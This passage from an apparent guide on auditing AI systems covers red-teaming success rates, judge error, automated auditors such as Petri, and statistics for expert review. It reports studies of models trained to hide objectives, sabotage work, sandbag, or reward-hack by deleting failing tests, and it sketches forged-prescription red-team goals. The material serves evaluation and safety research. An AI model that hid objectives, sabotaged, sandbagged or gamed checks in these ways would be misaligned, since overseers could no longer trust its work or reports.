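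Success rates in human campaigns also depend on whether they are counted per attempt or per puzzle. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a public site where visitors try to break AI systems set up as puzzles. 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the puzzles they tried.

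An average isn't enough to convert one kind of rate into the other with the formula, because the result also depends on how successes are spread across goals. Suppose two assistants both fail on 1% of single attempts. In the first, each of 100 harmful goals has a 1% chance of succeeding, so testers will reach about 98 of them after 392 attempts at each. In the second, one goal always succeeds and the other 99 never do, so testers will reach only one. An auditor who wants comparable results should report the number of attempts and successes for every goal, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

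The goals can also differ in how harmful they are. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examined ten requests that an earlier study had classed as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. According to the paper, complying would clearly break the policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly allowed in two. A high success rate on such a list shows little about safety. For the pharmacy assistant, a pharmacist could read the list of goals before testing and remove any that a customer could legitimately pursue.

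### What the judge adds to the rate

Two attack success rates may differ because of the judge, even when the goals and counting rules are identical. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that researchers often took their criteria from earlier datasets, classifiers or judging instructions without stating them. It then applied eight evaluators to identical outputs. The choice of evaluator and cutoff changed the success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. The experiment covered only two models and requests from one dataset, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

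Suppose the pharmacy assistant gives a forger useful help in 2% of attempts. The judge catches 90% of these failures but also wrongly flags 5% of the safe answers. The reported rate is then

$$0.90 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 98\% = 1.8\% + 4.9\% = 6.7\%$$

The reported rate of 6.7% is more than three times the true rate of 2%, and 73% of the flagged answers are harmless. The error also makes improvement harder to see. If the developer halves the true rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only to 5.9%.

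An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards to the true rate: (6.7 − 5) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 2%. But this estimate depends heavily on the false-flag rate. If the judge flags 4% of safe answers, the same 6.7% implies a true rate of 3.1%, and if it flags 6%, the true rate is 0.8%. Measuring a false-flag rate of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 safe answers with expert labels.

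When failures are rare, it's much cheaper to have experts read only the answers the judge flags, which is about 67 in 1,000 attempts. If the experts judge them correctly, they will confirm 18 and reject 49, giving a failure rate of 1.8%. This is slightly too low because the judge missed two failures.

False flags inflate the measured success rate more when one flagged answer in many attempts counts as a success. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of answers, attacks on an assistant that never fails would still appear to succeed on 64% of goals after 20 attempts at each.

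A judge may also make different mistakes on different systems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which testers succeed against each of two systems 50% of the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The judge reports a success rate of 60% for the first system and 46% for the second, because it wrongly flags more answers from the first and misses more successful attacks on the second. The paper therefore recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method.

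Human judges don't automatically solve the problem. Most of the practitioners who discussed judging in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) trusted people more than software. But their judges ranged from paid online workers to students and colleagues, and the study found no common standards for selecting them.

### How much results vary between testers

The Crucible data show roughly how much testers differ. Of the 1,674 users, 41.1% never solved a puzzle. The median user made 18 attempts, the average was 128, and one person made 37,698, or about 18% of all attempts. A success rate from such a group depends heavily on who took part and how long they kept trying.

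Mulla and colleagues also found that users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of the puzzles they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. On some puzzles that called for creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand did so faster than those who used automation.

The gap of about 22 points probably overstates the benefit of automation. Users chose their own method, and those able to write attack software were probably already more skilled. The classification also conflated automation with persistence, since any session with more than 1,000 requests counted as automated and any with ten or fewer counted as manual. People who combined both methods were counted as automated, although their success rate, 63.1%, was lower than the 76.9% for software alone. Dreadnode, the company that runs Crucible, did the analysis. The data end in March 2025, so they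 are weak evidence about current systems.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out two general problems with comparing human testers to software. An average over human testers includes many beginners, so it can understate how good the best testers are. Software may also make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person, so a lower success rate per attempt doesn't make it a worse attacker. It would be fairer to compare the two at equal cost or equal time, and to report results for the best testers as well as the average.

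Changing the attacker can even reverse a ranking. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) used seven language models to write 1,000 attacks each, designed to draw out bias against women, and tried them on four chatbots. With attacks from one of the seven models, the least fair chatbot could look like the fairest. But AI attackers can repeat an attack many times, and *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of attacker and target.

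A literature search found no study in which separate groups of human experts repeated a whole red-teaming campaign on the same unchanged system to measure how closely their findings agreed. The variation between teams, which an auditor would most like to know, therefore remains largely unmeasured.

An auditor can roughly estimate how many failures the testers in a single project missed by splitting them into two teams that don't communicate and comparing what they find. Biologists use similar overlaps to estimate the size of animal populations. Suppose one team finds 12 distinct failures, the other finds 10, and 4 appear on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's failures, so it probably found about a third of all failures, which suggests a total of about 30. The teams found 18 between them, which leaves about 12 undiscovered. This is probably an underestimate, because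 both teams tend to find the easy failures.

### Why a campaign counts as one trial

Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial because its prompts depend on one another. If an expert starts with a mistaken idea of where the weakness lies, 100 prompts may all fail for the same reason. A second trial requires a different tester who has no information from the first. Counting each prompt as a trial would exaggerate the evidence a hundredfold, and Kaur considers this the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the method.

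The value of a clean campaign depends on two probabilities. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a campaign produces a finding when the system has an unacceptable fault, and *q*₀ the chance that it produces one when the system is acceptable. A campaign that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the system is faulty by

$$\Lambda_0 = \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

Kaur expresses the result in *bits*, where one bit is enough evidence to double or halve the odds. With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.1, a clean campaign multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth, which amounts to 3.17 bits of evidence (log₂ 9). A fixed set of prompts needs about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, if the acceptable rate is 1 in 2,000.

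The strength of a finding as evidence depends on the campaign's success rate against sound systems as well as faulty ones. The table compares four kinds of campaign. The rates for the first two come from Kaur's examples. The last column gives *q*₁/*q*₀, the factor by which a finding raises the odds that the system is faulty.

| Finding if faulty (*q*₁) | Finding if acceptable (*q*₀) | Clean campaign cuts the odds by | Bits | A finding raises the odds by |
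|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 3.17 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.5 | 0.58 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 0.93 | 10 |

In the third row, the testers break acceptable and faulty systems equally often, so their result provides no evidence about which kind they faced. This could easily happen if skilled testers can get something embarrassing out of almost any system in two weeks. The auditor can lower *q*₀ by counting only findings that meet the threat model's definition of a success and that a second person has reproduced. The fourth row describes a team that misses half of all faults but rarely raises a false alarm. Its findings deserve attention, but a campaign in which it finds nothing is weak evidence of safety.

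If campaigns are independent, their reductions in the odds multiply. The regulator from the section on claims, whose standard requires cutting the odds 100-fold, would need three clean campaigns of the first kind, because two would cut the odds only 81-fold and three would cut them 729-fold.

Teams with similar training may miss the same things, though. Suppose that half of a team's 10% chance of missing a fault comes from faults in places no team would think to look. Three campaigns that find nothing then cut the odds of a fault by a factor of only about 15. Recruiting a fraud investigator, a pharmacist and a software security specialist for separate campaigns would probably provide more evidence than hiring the same security firm three times.

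Kaur uses rates like 0.9 and 0.1 as illustrations, not estimates for any real method. Developers often build the models needed to measure *q*₁, but Kaur says almost none report the result.

### Testing the testers with a planted fault

To measure *q*₁, an auditor needs a *positive control*, a system known to have the fault. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) reports a test that used one. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025), four human teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. It had learned in training to exploit systematic biases in reward models (programs that score a model's answers during training) and to conceal that it was doing so. One such bias was a preference for answers that end with film recommendations. The organisers knew the objective, so they could check each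 team's conclusion against the truth, which is impossible when testers examine an ordinary product.

Such exercises are hard to repeat. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that people can't play the same game twice because they already know the answer. Auditors also vary in skill, and according to the paper, recruiting enough experts for statistically meaningful results is nearly impossible. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Even if all four succeeded, the result would show with 95% confidence only that such teams find the fault at least 47% of the time. An exercise that uses a single, faulty model also can't measure how often teams would report a fault in a sound one.

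In a later exercise, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and also included two benign models. A researcher who didn't know which was which worked with an AI auditing agent and identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded incriminating behaviour by the other two, but the researcher found it only by reading the most suspicious of thousands of transcripts.

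This is encouraging evidence for having an expert read the transcripts, but five models are too few to establish the two rates. Three detections out of three are compatible with a true *q*₁ as low as 37%, and no false accusations out of two are compatible with a *q*₀ as high as 78%. The saboteurs also did not try to hide, and Treutlein and colleagues expect subtle sabotage to be much harder to find.

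A planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. When Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model from the first exercise, two questioning techniques revealed almost nothing in the copy, though they had revealed relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of the original's responses. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours in 56 models using different training methods. With the most successful set of tools, an AI investigator identified the behaviour in 58% of runs overall. It succeeded in more than 80% of runs when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, which implies about 31% when the model had learned from example conversations. If a campaign uses only one control, the same testers can therefore look excellent or poor depending on which control it is. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a team couldn't even reliably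 tell models that deliberately underperformed from benign ones.

For the pharmacy assistant, the developer could train several versions that help forgers in different circumstances, add some versions without this fault, and give them all to the testers unlabeled. Each test would need testers who hadn't been told which versions were faulty or how. To show with 95% confidence that the campaign finds such a fault at least 90% of the time, the testers would have to find it in 29 tests in a row.

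## Intermediate methods: automated auditors, long tasks and assisted experts

Unlike a human, an AI agent acting as the tester starts each run with no memory of the last, so an auditor can repeat the test as often as the budget allows. The agent also adapts to the answers it gets, which a fixed list of questions can't do. The auditor can also get more realism than a fixed test provides, without paying for a full human campaign, by setting the system long tasks or giving human testers AI help.

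### One run of an automated auditor

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool that uses three language models. The *auditor model* runs the test, the *target* is the model under test, and the *judge model* scores the result.

To test the pharmacy assistant, a person writes a short instruction in plain language, such as "Play a customer who has lost a prescription for a strong painkiller. Start with ordinary questions, then try to learn what a pharmacist checks on a paper prescription." The auditor model then writes the target's operating instructions, invents tools for it, such as a search of customer records, and sends the first message. When the target uses a tool, the auditor model makes up the result. If the target refuses a request, the auditor model can roll the conversation back and try another approach. Afterwards, the judge model quotes the passages relevant to its verdict,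 writes a summary and scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 36 qualities, such as deceiving the user. A person then sorts the transcripts by score and reads the worst ones.

This procedure can find failures that appear only after several exchanges, and it makes scenarios easy to vary. Anthropic used it to study whether models acting as agents in fictional organisations would report wrongdoing to outsiders. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was dumping clean water into the ocean. An auditor who had tried only a scenario with real wrongdoing would have thought the score measured how models respond to wrongdoing, when it partly measured how they respond to a suspicious-sounding story.

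The auditor model can also spoil the test. In some early runs it asked the target, "Are there any authorities that should know?", so the test measured whether the target would follow a hint rather than act on its own. The auditor's messages also don't read like a customer's. They contained 5.8 times as many questions as real chat logs and used the word "curious" 233 times as often. Because Petri simulates the target's surroundings, it doesn't normally test the chatbot that customers use. An add-on called Dish, which Anthropic announced with Petri 3.0 in 2026, runs the target with the instructions and software of its real deployment.

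Results vary with the models in the other two roles. When the same judge model scored a transcript twice, the two scores had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Averaging *k* verdicts raises a reliability of *r* to

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

so two verdicts from the same judge would give about 0.86 to 0.92. Averaging wouldn't remove a bias like that of GPT-5, which rated three OpenAI models as better behaved than other judges did. Auditor models also make mistakes of their own. Gemini 2.5 Pro, in that role, mistook itself for the target in about 10% of transcripts.

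Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because they depend on which scenarios the tester chose. They therefore can't support the claim that fewer than 1 in 100 answers are dangerous. Bloom, a related tool now integrated with Petri, examines one chosen behaviour in more depth and tries to measure how often it occurs. Because a model writes the scenarios, the result doesn't show how often customers would encounter the behaviour.

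### What a run costs and what it can miss

Automated auditors most clearly save people's time. Anthropic reports that one experiment took more than an afternoon to build from scratch and about 15 minutes to recreate with Petri. The report gives no price per run, but it can be roughly estimated from the number of tokens processed. Each model processes the whole conversation again at every turn, so in a conversation of *n* turns that ends at *L* tokens, it processes about *nL*/2 tokens. With 40 turns and 40,000 tokens, the auditor and target models each process about 800,000 tokens. At an assumed $3 per million tokens, the conversation costs about $4.80, and each judge that reads it once adds $0.12.

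The pilot in Anthropic's report used 111 instructions and five auditor models, which makes 555 conversations for each target, and five judges scored every one. At these assumed prices, the conversations would cost about $2,700 and the 2,775 verdicts about $330. Extra judges are therefore cheap compared with extra conversations. Longer conversations are expensive, because doubling the length roughly quadruples the amount of text to process. (The estimate leaves out charges for generated text, as well as discounts for text the provider has recently processed.)

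An automated auditor can miss faults even if it is cheap to run. The AI investigator in AuditBench missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs, even with its best tools. If such an investigator never raised a false alarm, a run that found nothing would still cut the odds of a fault by a factor of only about 2.4 (1/0.42). A second such run by the same investigator would cut them by less.

### How the auditor model's briefing changes the result

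Two auditors could both use Petri on the same system and give the auditor model different background material to study. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, measured how much difference that makes. They tested coding agents for three faults:

- *harmful compliance*, which means carrying out a harmful request built into ordinary work
- *sycophancy*, here endorsing a defective code change under pressure from the user
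- *reward hacking*, here making a project's checks report success without doing the work

Two auditor models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, each tested two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The auditor model worked with no extra material, with a real codebase to draw on, or with transcripts of the target's answers on a related benchmark. Each combination had 20 conversations, and a panel of three other models scored them. These are the average scores for reward hacking, where 10 is worst:

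| Auditor model and target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol testing DeepSeek | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol testing Grok | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok testing DeepSeek | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok testing Grok | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok's score ranged from 1.3 to 9.1, even though the targets were the same throughout. An auditor who used only GPT-5.6 Sol with no extra material would have reported almost no reward hacking. The order of the two targets also changed. With Grok as the auditor model, Grok scored worse than DeepSeek in two conditions and slightly better in the third, although the gap in the third is small enough to be chance.

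Unexpectedly, the transcripts seem to have helped mainly because they came with the abstract of the benchmark's paper, which mentions tricks such as deleting failing tests. When Slater and colleagues supplied the abstract alone, most of the increase remained, so the auditor model had apparently learned more about how agents cheat than about this particular target.

They then repeated the experiment with another team's instructions for provoking reward hacking. Transcripts no longer raised the scores, but a library of codebases still lowered them in three of the four pairs. With the other team's yes-or-no scoring, neither effect was statistically significant.

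The study found no consistent effect on harmful compliance or sycophancy, but scores for individual auditor-target pairs changed a lot. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the codebase lowered DeepSeek's sycophancy score from 5.7 to 4.1 and raised Grok's from 3.4 to 5.0. The harmful-compliance comparison covers only the Grok auditor, because safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts as a possible cybersecurity risk in two of the three conditions.

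The three judges agreed moderately on the behaviour scores, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure of agreement) between 0.63 and 0.75. For ratings of how realistic the scenarios were, alpha was 0.15 or lower. Slater and colleagues attribute this to most scenarios getting similar ratings. That is plausible, but the ratings are still little use for telling a fairly realistic scenario from a very realistic one. The researchers collected no human ratings, and Anthropic's report on Petri gives no figure for agreement with people. There is therefore some evidence that these judges agree with one another, but none that their ratings are correct.

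The codebase clearly raised average realism ratings in only two reward-hacking pairs, both with Grok as the auditor model, from 6.8 to 8.3 and from 6.3 to 7.5. The same two pairs had the large drops in reward hacking. Perhaps targets cheat less in realistic projects, or perhaps the codebase tied the auditor model to a scenario with fewer chances to cheat. The other two pairs don't help distinguish between these explanations, because their reward-hacking scores were already near the minimum.

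A similar problem appeared when Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) made scenarios more realistic. The new versions placed opportunities for misbehaviour later in the conversation, among routine material, and some targets missed them. A low score could then mean either that the target behaved well or that it missed the chance to misbehave. An auditor can reduce this ambiguity by reporting how many conversations reached the point where the target had to choose.

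How to brief an auditor model depends on the claim being tested. To test whether anyone can get the pharmacy assistant to explain how to forge a prescription, the auditor should give several auditor models the best material available and look at the worst result. To compare two versions of the assistant, the auditor should use the same instructions, background material and auditor models for both, and publish them.

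### Long tasks and partial credit

A long task has a set goal, like an item in a fixed test, but the system must take many steps to reach it. The pharmacy chain might give its assistant a simulated customer account with 30 prescriptions and ask it to find a dangerous combination, contact the prescriber and arrange a replacement. This tests whether the assistant can keep track of its work and recover from mistakes, which separate questions can't show.

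Counting only complete successes may give the auditor very little information. Suppose a task has ten stages, the agent has the same chance of completing each, and it stops at the first failure. *Partial credit* gives the agent one-tenth of the marks for each stage it completes.

| Chance of completing each stage | Completes the whole task | Average partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 10% |
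| 70% | 2.8% | 23% |
| 90% | 35% | 59% |
| 95% | 60% | 76% |

With 20 such tasks, an auditor who counts only complete successes has a 55% chance of seeing none from either the 50% agent or the 70% agent. With partial credit, the agents average 10% and 23%, a difference that is just about detectable with 20 tasks. Among strong agents, partial credit can hide a difference, since going from 90% to 95% per stage raises the rate of complete success by 25 percentage points but the average partial-credit score by only 17.

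Partial credit also depends on a judgment about what each stage is worth. An assistant that finds the dangerous combination but never contacts anyone hasn't helped the customer, even if it scores 60%. An auditor testing a claim about usefulness should therefore report complete successes as well. If the claim is that a system can't do something dangerous, the furthest stage it reached is often more informative, because it shows how close the system came.

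Long tasks are expensive, so a test usually contains few of them. The research-replication test priced earlier cost about $9,500 for 20 papers, or $475 each. At a success rate near 50%, 20 tasks give a standard error of 11 percentage points. Halving that error would take 80 tasks and about $38,000 at the same price per task.

Claims about long tasks often compare the system with people, for example "this agent can do work that takes a software engineer a full day". Such a claim needs a *human baseline*, a measurement of how long skilled people take on the same task. METR's suite contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only 5 have measured human times, and the other 26 have estimates.

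Having three people attempt each of the 26 remaining tasks would take at least 624 hours, or $62,400 at an assumed $100 an hour. If half the attempts failed and the auditor needed three successes per task, the cost would be about $125,000. Even then, if individual times typically differ from the average by a factor of two, an average of three would still be off by a factor of about 1.5. The auditor also has to report the failed attempts, because people who finish a hard task are probably faster than those who give up, so the successful times alone would make the task look shorter than it is.

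### Labels that are correct but misleading

Long tasks produce transcripts that few people have time to read, so auditors use software to label them. The software might record whether the agent finished, whether it checked its work and whether an early error affected the answer.

In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) tested such labels by having eight models solve arithmetic word problems with a calculator that corrupted 15% of its results at random. Because the researchers knew every true value, they could compare the labels with what had happened.

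In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the model carried on with 6 without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error. The program looked for repeated calculations, so it correctly labelled the run as containing no check. But someone reading only that label would think the model had used the wrong result, when it had actually corrected it. Depending on the model, models silently corrected between 10% and 85% of the faults whose outcome the software could determine.

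The program also made the opposite mistake, counting it as careful checking when a model stuck in a loop repeated its calculations. One of the researchers reviewed 81 labels about checking and agreed with 83% of them. Cohen's kappa was only 0.29, because most runs contained no checking.

Two people who couldn't see the labels judged 40 randomly chosen runs, and their agreement was no better (kappa 0.29). "Checked its work" was too vague for people to apply consistently, so adding more human reviewers wouldn't have resolved the disagreement. The auditor has to decide whether a silent correction counts and then write the rule.

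The software around the agent can also distort results. On a chemistry task, one model appeared to answer 52% of questions correctly even when every tool worked, but it answered 97% correctly on the runs that the server handled properly. In most of the other runs, the server failed to recognise the model's requests to use a tool, and a score based only on final answers counted those runs as the model's failures.

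Comparing groups of runs can mislead even when every run is labelled correctly. A model that is doing badly uses its calculator more often, so it is more likely to encounter a calculator error. One model's accuracy was about 26 points lower in runs with a calculator error than in runs without one. When Adeniji and colleagues instead compared runs by whether the *first* calculation was wrong, which chance alone decided, the gap fell to 8.4 points.

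The chemistry task also shows that a label from an easy test may be a poor guide to behavior on a hard one. Three models repeated a faulty calculation in 41% to 70% of arithmetic cases, but none of the five models tested did so in chemistry, where the numbers were molecular energies that a model can't easily work out for itself. The share of wrong calculator results that the models used rose from 11% in arithmetic to 63% in chemistry. The two tasks involved different kinds of errors, so the size of that rise is uncertain. Even so, an assistant that catches a mistake in a simple dose calculation may not question a wrong entry in a customer's medical record.

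Adeniji and colleagues recommend storing four things with every label: the evidence for it, whether the question applied to that run, whether something cut the run short, and any human correction. This takes little work when the software first produces the labels, and it lets the auditor update old results when the rule improves. After researchers revised the program that tracked whether errors spread, the number of undecided cases for one model fell from 56 of 155 to 6, with no new runs.

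### Dividing the work between people and AI

An auditor can also leave people in charge and automate only parts of their work. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, built a system for testing shopping chatbots after 15 consultations with practitioners. It divides the work like this:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Devising attacks | AI suggests, the tester chooses or writes their own |
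| Reading the replies and deciding what to try next | The tester |
| Spotting failures | AI flags them, the tester confirms or rejects |
| Writing the report | AI drafts, the tester edits |
| Grouping findings from many sessions | AI |
| Deciding which findings matter | Staff responsible for the chatbot |

Seventy-one students, most of whom had never done any red-teaming, each spent 12 minutes testing a chatbot with AI help and 12 minutes without it, in varying order. The average success rate rose from 4.0% without help to 14.2% with it. The students reported 11 successes from 248 attempts without help and 51 from 310 with it, or one success for every 77 minutes of testing without help and one for every 17 minutes with it.

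The students judged their own successes, and in the assisted sessions they could see the AI's verdict. The AI flagged a failure in 89% of assisted attempts, and some students complained that it flagged harmless replies, so more lenient judging may explain part of the increase. It would take a lot of leniency to explain all of it. If all 11 unassisted successes were genuine, experts would have to reject 40 of the 51 assisted ones (78%) to eliminate the difference.

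The AI's influence on the written record is easier to see. When the AI flagged a failure, students assigned the same category as the AI 96% of the time. They submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. The tester formally has the final say, but the report often contains the AI's assessment under the tester's name. An auditor who wants two separate judgments can have the tester record a verdict before seeing the AI's.

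Suggestions also make testers more alike. Each student tried more kinds of attack with suggestions, 3.3 on average against 2.5, but the group had already covered every kind without them. Six students said the suggestions had influenced or narrowed their own ideas. Fifty testers who use the same generator therefore provide less independent evidence than fifty who don't. The same is true of prompts written from a shared template.

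The system makes it easier to repeat an attack. Four practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed saw it as part of a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting, and one asked whether she could replay a successful attack after a fix. If the system saves the full conversation and the version of every model involved, testers can reuse a failure that one of them found by luck as an item in a fixed test. The practitioners also wanted evidence that the AI helpers were up to date. Without a record of versions, auditors couldn't rule out that a drop in failures came from a weaker attack generator.

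### Judging plans without carrying them out

Some tasks are too dangerous to complete even in a laboratory, which is why the laboratory trial of novices used separate, harmless tasks. An auditor can instead ask people to plan the dangerous task, with or without the AI system, and have experts judge whether each plan would work. To test the pharmacy assistant, 30 people might each plan how to get a controlled medicine with a forged prescription, half of them using the assistant. Pharmacists would then score each plan from 1 to 10 without knowing whether the assistant had been used.

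This covers the whole scheme, unlike a trial with separate tasks, and it's fairly cheap. Six pharmacists who spend 20 minutes on each of 30 plans need 60 hours, which would cost $9,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. The panel's size matters because experts disagree. If one pharmacist's scores have a reliability of 0.4, the formula for averaging verdicts gives a reliability of 0.67 for three pharmacists and 0.80 for six.

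The panel can't observe whether the planner could carry out the plan. Specialists may be poor at guessing this, since the forecasts before the laboratory trial were too optimistic. A higher score for plans written with the assistant therefore supports the claim that the assistant improves plans. To support the claim that it makes forgery more likely to succeed, the auditor also needs evidence about the steps where plans usually fail, such as whether a working pharmacist would notice something wrong with a harmless specimen.

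## Combining cheap and expert evidence

Six pharmacists can score 30 plans, but few auditors could pay them to read 10,000 of the assistant's answers. A language model can score all 10,000, with experts checking some of them. An auditor who wants to estimate how often the assistant fails can have experts label a random sample, then use their verdicts to correct the model's average score. If the goal is to find as many failures as possible, experts can read the answers the model flags.

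An invented example illustrates both. The pharmacy chain has a log of 10,000 answers about medicines, and 120 of them (1.2%) are dangerous, so the claim that fewer than 1 in 100 are dangerous is false. A model judge costs $0.10 per answer, catches 80% of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. A panel of physicians costs $200 per answer, and its verdict counts as the truth.

### Correcting the judge's average

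The judge flags 294 answers, or 2.9%, which is more than double the true rate. Suppose the physicians read 500 answers chosen at random and find 7 dangerous (1.4%), while the judge flagged 18 of the same 500 (3.6%). In this sample the judge's rate was 2.2 points too high, so the auditor subtracts 2.2 points from 2.9% and gets about 0.7%. If *F* is the judge's verdict, *Y* the physicians' verdict, *N* the number of answers and *S* the random sample of *n*, the estimate is

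$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}(Y_i - F_i)$$

Over many repetitions this averages out to the true rate, however biased the judge is. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, gives its variance as

$$V = \frac{\sigma^2_F}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{Y-F}}{n}$$

The cheap scores make the first term small, but the second depends on how much the judge and the physicians differ from case to case. Here they differ so much that the correction has a standard error of 0.65 percentage points. The physicians' 500 verdicts alone have a standard error of 0.49 points, so the auditor would have done better to use only those.

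Giving the judge less weight solves this. The weighted estimate starts from the physicians' rate and adjusts it for how many flagged answers their sample happened to contain:

$$\hat\mu_\lambda = \bar Y_n + \lambda\,(\bar F_N - \bar F_n)$$

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value is the slope of the line that predicts *Y* from *F*. About 33% of flagged answers are dangerous, compared with 0.2% of the others, so λ is about 0.32. The sample contained slightly too many flagged answers (3.6%, against 2.9% of all answers), so the estimate falls from 1.4% to 1.2%. The standard error is now 0.42 percentage points.

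Survey statisticians have long used this approach, which they call *two-phase sampling*. They take a cheap measurement of everyone and an expensive one of a subset. *Optimal multi-wave sampling for regression modelling in two-phase designs* (2020) traces the stratified form to a 1938 paper by Jerzy Neyman. In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference*, which uses the output of any predictive model as the cheap measurement. A follow-up, PPI++, added a way to tune the weight λ.

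### Why the sample has to be random

The correction assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes inside the sample as outside it. If the physicians read only flagged answers, they would confirm a third of them, and the auditor would conclude that the judge's rate is 67 points too high. Subtracting 67 points from 2.9% gives a failure rate of minus 64%. An auditor would notice that this is impossible, but subtler selection produces wrong rates that look plausible. For example, the physicians might read mostly short conversations to save time, while most of the dangerous answers the judge misses are in long ones.

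The answers don't all need the same chance of being selected for expert review, as long as the auditor knows each one's chance and none is zero. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, weights each expert label by the inverse of that chance. Because the auditor sets the chances, the estimate stays valid even if the LLM judge predicts the experts' labels badly. Kim also calculates that sending experts more of the kinds of case that the judge handles poorly reduces the number of expert labels needed by up to 12.9% when the judge is very good on some kinds and nearly useless on others, but by only about 2% when the gap is moderate.

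The gain can be much larger when failures are rare and the auditor samples flagged and passed answers at different rates. In the example, 111 flagged and 389 passed answers give a standard error of 0.28 points, against 0.42 for 500 answers chosen with equal probability. But the 389 passed answers would contain about one dangerous answer on average, and none 38% of the time. In that case, the auditor's calculated margin of error would be far too narrow, and the auditor should use the rule of three for the passed group instead.

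Using earlier verdicts to choose which answers the physicians review next is harder to do correctly. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work in this area assumes the choice doesn't depend on preferences already observed. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that estimating the best sampling rule from the data can create dependencies between cases, which complicates the statistics. Unless the auditor has a method designed for this, it is safer to set each answer's chance of selection before the physicians start.

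### How much expert work remains

With equal selection chances and the best λ, Kim's variance formula can be written as

$$V = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1-\rho^2}{n} + \frac{\rho^2}{N}\right)$$

where σ² is the variance of the expert verdicts and ρ is their correlation with the cheap scores. The cheap scores can explain a share ρ² of the variation, and only expert labels reduce the error from the rest.

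Let an expert label cost *cₑ* and a cheap score *cₘ*. At the best split of the budget, an extra dollar reduces the variance equally whichever way the auditor spends it. This means that (1 − ρ²)/(*n*²*cₑ*) equals ρ²/(*N*²*cₘ*), so

$$\frac{N}{n} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\sqrt{\frac{c_e}{c_m}}$$

Putting this ratio back into the variance gives the cost of reaching a given precision, as a share of what it would cost with experts alone:

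$$\frac{C}{C_{\text{expert}}} = \left(\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\sqrt{\frac{c_m}{c_e}}\right)^2$$

The table applies this to an auditor who wants the precision of 400 expert labels, which would cost $80,000 at $200 each. Cheap scores cost $0.10 each.

| Correlation | Expert labels | Cheap scores | Total cost | Share of expert-only cost | Share if cheap scores were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 367 | 5,200 | $73,800 | 92% | 91% |
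| 0.5 | 304 | 7,800 | $61,600 | 77% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 148 | 8,800 | $30,500 | 38% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 80 | 7,300 | $16,600 | 21% | 19% |

Even if cheap scores were free, the share would fall only to 1 − ρ², the *proxy floor*. At these prices the auditor is already close to that floor, so a cheaper judge would save almost nothing. A judge whose scores correlate more strongly with the expert labels could save a lot. The price of a cheap score matters more when it is higher. At a correlation of 0.5, a cheap score is worth buying only if it costs less than about 7% of an expert label.

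The floor depends on the sampling plan. In the pharmacy example, sampling flagged and passed answers at different rates would lower it from 75% to about 32%, but the same difficulty in calculating the margin of error would remain.

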